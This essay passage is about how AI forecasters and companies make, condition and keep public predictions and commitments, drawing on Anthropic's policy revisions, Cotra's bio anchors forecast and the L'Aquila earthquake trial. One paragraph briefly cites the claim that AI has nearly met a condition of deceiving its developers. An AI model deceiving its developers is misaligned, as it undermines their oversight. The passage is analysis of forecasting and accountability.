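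An outside judge could have removed some of this pressure. Under the old policy, Anthropic made the promise, decided whether its condition had been met, and could rewrite the promise before that happened. A company that changes a commitment before reaching the threshold hasn't technically broken it, but people had valued this one because they expected it to still be in force at that point.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he gives it credit for saying so in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, who thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but should still be held accountable. This seems fair, since a company that makes a promise it can't keep has either misjudged what it could do or let people believe too much, and its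 next promise deserves less trust. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

Conditions can also lose their force without anyone rewriting them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed signs of deceiving its developers, and argues that AI has since met or nearly met their conditions. This is suggestive, but such conditions are easy to choose in hindsight. A commitment actually published in 2020 would be much better evidence.

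### Do people remember the condition?

The evidence from these cases is anecdotal. An escape clause in Anthropic's old policy, quoted by Mowshowitz, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act. Many readers seem to have remembered only the promise to pause. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

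They may never have heard the condition, however. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic says that Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that none of those employees described it as depending on what other companies did.

As with *AI 2027*, readers of *Situational Awareness* repeated the date and left out the doubts around it, which were harder to repeat. Harris and Edison both describe the essay as "predicting" or having "predicted" AGI by 2027, even though it had influenced Harris's thinking and Edison had graded its main claims one by one. Aschenbrenner encouraged this reading by writing "on course".

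### Writing a conditional that can fail

A good conditional needs a condition that someone other than the speaker can check, a probability that it will hold, and a date. It is better still if the speaker also says what to expect if the condition doesn't hold. Here is an invented example:

"I think there is a 70% chance that the computing power used to train the largest AI model will at least triple every year until the end of 2028, according to a named public database. If it does, I think there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2029, as judged by a named panel. If it doesn't, I think the chance is 10%."

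The overall chance is then

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%

A journalist with room for only one number can use the 31%. The speaker also can't use a failed condition as an excuse, because every row of the table now leads to a score. If the growth stops and AI does the job anyway, the forecast of 10% gets a very bad Brier score of 0.9² = 0.81.

The same approach works for a warning, with one probability if people act and another if they don't. A company making a commitment should also let outsiders decide whether its AI has reached the threshold, and state in the same sentence as the promise what would release the company from it.

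## Saying nothing in public

Forecasters who don't want to publish a date, a range or a condition can keep their forecast to themselves. But people mean different things by "keeping quiet about AI", and some of these still involve making claims that can turn out to be wrong.

| What the speaker does | Example | What could still count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to give a date | "I don't know when AGI will arrive" | They hint at a date somewhere else |
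| Warns without a date | "Superhuman AI would kill everyone" | Superhuman AI arrives and nobody dies |
| Warns only in private | A confidential talk to funders | The harm comes and the public had no warning |
| Reassures | "There is no danger" | The harm comes |

Reassurance isn't really silence, but it is what officials often offer when they don't want to give a warning.

### Why people keep quiet

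A speaker who never gives a date can't be quoted on it later. If Hinton had kept his forecast about radiologists to himself, his opponents would have had no clip of it. Silence can also protect allies, because a failed promise can harm people who made no promises themselves, as may have happened to British AI researchers in 1973.

Some people also fear that talking about powerful AI will encourage others to build it. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the claim is plausible. By then Yudkowsky had mostly stopped giving dates, after his early ones failed, so leaving dates out of predictions may not remove this risk. Only silence about the whole subject would remove it, and silence would achieve much less now that companies spend hundreds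 of billions of dollars on AI.

*Enough about AI timelines* gives a reason to leave out dates while still talking about the danger. It describes people who abandon projects that might be most useful in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. It gives no figure for how many people have done this.

### How silence looks to other people

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that people hide their worries about AI because they fear looking foolish. In a passage reprinted in *What's a fire alarm for?*, he pointed out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. People leave when the alarm rings because they know nobody will laugh at them for leaving. He thought there would be no such alarm for AGI.

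He relied on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it. Only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of the groups nobody reported the smoke. If each person had acted as they would have alone, at least one would have spoken up in

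1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of the groups, instead of three out of eight. Each person seems to have taken the others' silence as a sign that there was nothing to worry about. AI researchers who keep their fears private could mislead one another in the same way. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears in public to sound sensible would be an example, if it is true.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) doubts that embarrassment explains so much. According to a summary of her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, people often ignore real fire alarms, and in one experiment they kept filling out questionnaires while one rang. Grace still thinks that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching. On either view, an expert who says nothing can make other people feel safer than the expert does.

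### The biological anchors forecast

The main argument about whether to publish AI timelines concerns a 169-page report from 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She used biology to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive. She meant AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, enough to make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year.

Cotra began by estimating how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she made several guesses, which she called anchors. One of the lowest, about 10²⁸ operations, was based on the computing a human brain does during a lifetime of learning. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was based on the computing done by every animal brain in the history of evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train.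 She gave each anchor a weight, then estimated how fast the gap between existing training runs and the anchors would close as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and better algorithms reduced the number of operations needed.

Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and concluded that most of the method had worked. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and Cotra came close on how much companies would spend. But her numbers implied that effective computing power would grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Suppose that the AI needs 10³⁴ operations, which is 11 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. The time to close that gap is

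11 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 20 years, or 11 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11 years

(Her own median was later than either figure suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow down.)

Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match an old program halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 70% a year, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this part. An updated version of her model that uses the measured growth rates gives 2030.

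In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for when AI would transform the world economy to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of the year, which is an easier milestone.

The 2020 forecast hasn't strictly failed, because 2052 is still far away. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, thinks a median of about 2050 is still reasonable for an economic change that large, though his own is 2045. But a reader who planned for AI in the 2050s would have been badly surprised by 2026.

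### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (20 December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad beliefs control its grants and of promoting those beliefs over better ones. His examples were Cotra's median and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

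Yudkowsky compared the funder to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. While someone else shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, this passenger announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within a week. He meant that a small probability from a respected source can calm people who were about to act. If he is right, publishing a cautious forecast can do more harm than saying nothing.

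*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a researcher whose former centre had received Open Philanthropy money agreed that the funder's view in 2020 was roughly a 30-year median timeline and a 10% risk. But the researcher thought this view had made little difference to grants for technical work, because people prefer to plan for the scenarios they can still influence, which are the ones where AI comes soon.

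Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen Open Philanthropy's AI work, also replied. In 2021 he had given at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2060. He now gives more than 50% by about 2031, and accepts that his old forecast may count as bad. But he said his decisions hadn't depended on his median, because he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He also said that very few people he knew of had disagreed with him at the time and made forecasts that were as specific and more accurate, and that Yudkowsky's statements tended to be vague.

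Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He thinks researchers who take money from a funder with long timelines tend to write papers that do more harm than good. Someone could test both views by going through the grants one by one, but the replies mostly relied on memory.

### Does "I don't know" imply a date?

Yudkowsky defended his own vagueness by saying that "I don't know" is better than "a bunch of wrong stuff". He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way her estimate was off, her timelines were too long.

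One critic answered that Yudkowsky had implied a date anyway. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone before 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which would be in about 2028. The critic took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's median and thought Yudkowsky would prove more accurate than Cotra if AI able to destroy humanity arrived before 2037, and less accurate if it came later. The critic put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at about 55%.

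Both remarks were partly jokes, so they are weak evidence of his median. In his serious reply to Cotra, he called a median of 2050 too long, which implies only that he put the chance of AGI by 2050 above 50%. His own median could have been 2030 or 2045. Someone can also think a forecaster's reasoning foolish without being sure that the date is wrong, so calling people fools for believing in 2050 doesn't show that Yudkowsky was confident AGI would arrive by 2037. The critic had argued that it did, because the insult would be very unfair if AGI arrived later.

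A forecaster can decline to give a number and still be useful. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* was asked in 2015 to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the commenter explained this in the report and included a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond. An AI forecaster could do the same, though a government deciding how soon to act would still want to know how likely each path was.

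### Warnings given in private

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter was anonymous, named nobody, and was recalling an event from seven years earlier. If the account is accurate, some people close to a major funder thought AI might come soon, while the funder's best-known forecast pointed to the 2050s.

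The philosopher Toby Ord told Yudkowsky about a similar case. In 2017 Ord asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing when they expected AGI, without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord, whose own median was 2034, thinks the dates have held up well, and they look better than 2052.

But the public got no benefit from them in 2017. Nobody outside could plan around 2034, credit the forecasters, or check that Ord hadn't forgotten a worse exercise. Even his friend William MacAskill slightly misremembered Ord's median, as 15 years away instead of 17. Silence can also mean that the public hears only the boldest forecast. If only the person who said 2024 had gone public, people would have heard a date that has since passed, and they wouldn't have known that most colleagues expected to wait at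 least eight years longer.

Someone in the discussion suggested that people who can't publish their beliefs should publish hashes of them. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. It is practically impossible to work out a long text from its hash, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it gives the same code. A forecaster could therefore post the hash in 2018 and the forecast in 2028. The text would need some random characters, because otherwise a reader could hash every likely year and see which one matched. Forecasters would also have to say how many hashes they were posting, or they could post hashes of twenty forecasts with different dates and reveal only the right one. Publishing hashes would give forecasters a track record without giving anyone else more time to prepare.

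Keeping a criticism private can also have a downside. Yudkowsky wrote that when he saw the title *AI 2027*, he thought its authors were sacrificing their future credibility for short-term gains. He said nothing because he expected them to ignore him. One author replied that the team had interviewed him for the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky called his silence a possible error.

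### Did publishing hurt Cotra?

Cotra attracted criticism that she would have avoided by staying silent. Yudkowsky calls estimates like hers "facially absurd". *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that her forecast was bad and probably made effective altruists' policies worse, though it doesn't measure the effect and doesn't really hold the mistake against her.

Publishing also let other people correct her. Daniel Kokotajlo went through her spreadsheet, changed the numbers he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. He says his later work built on hers. Yudkowsky objects that a model which can give either 2030 or 2050 only reflects its user's intuitions. Kokotajlo accepts that intuitions matter, but says working with the model changed his.

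Cotra's career doesn't seem to have suffered. She now works at METR, and in September 2026 she was due to brief senators alongside Hinton. Ord's colleagues got no criticism for their dates, but they also got no credit until he revealed them eight years later. But Cotra had a well-known employer and revised her forecast within two years, so an unknown researcher who published the same report and then defended it might have done much worse.

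### Reassurance at L'Aquila

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, had warned of a large one nearby. It didn't come, and the authorities reported him to the police for causing alarm.

On 31 March the national commission on major risks met in the city. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists don't accept the reasoning about energy, since a run of small earthquakes makes a large one somewhat more likely, though still improbable on any given day. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a repeat of the city's great earthquake of 1703 was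 unlikely soon but that nobody could rule it out.

Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Two noticeable shocks had come a few hours earlier. Relatives of some of the dead said their families used to go outdoors after tremors like these, but had stayed inside because of the officials' statements. Sleeping in a car for a night is a minor inconvenience, so by the cost rule for warnings, even a small chance of collapse could have justified it for people in old stone houses.

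In October 2012 an Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific and technical experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about whether they had assessed the risk properly and whether they had given the public misleading information, but many newspapers reported that the scientists had been convicted for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

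Giuliani's false alarm brought him a police complaint, while De Bernardinis's reassurance led to a criminal conviction, in large part because people died and he had official duties. A podcast guest talking about AI has no such duties. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030 is also a reassurance, but he couldn't be tried if it proved wrong because no courts would exist. Someone who gave a false reassurance about a smaller harm, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, could more easily face consequences.

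The L'Aquila verdict may have made Italian officials quicker to warn the public. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, authorities in the Garfagnana valley in Tuscany told people that a strong shock was possible. Thousands spent the night outside, but no strong earthquake came.
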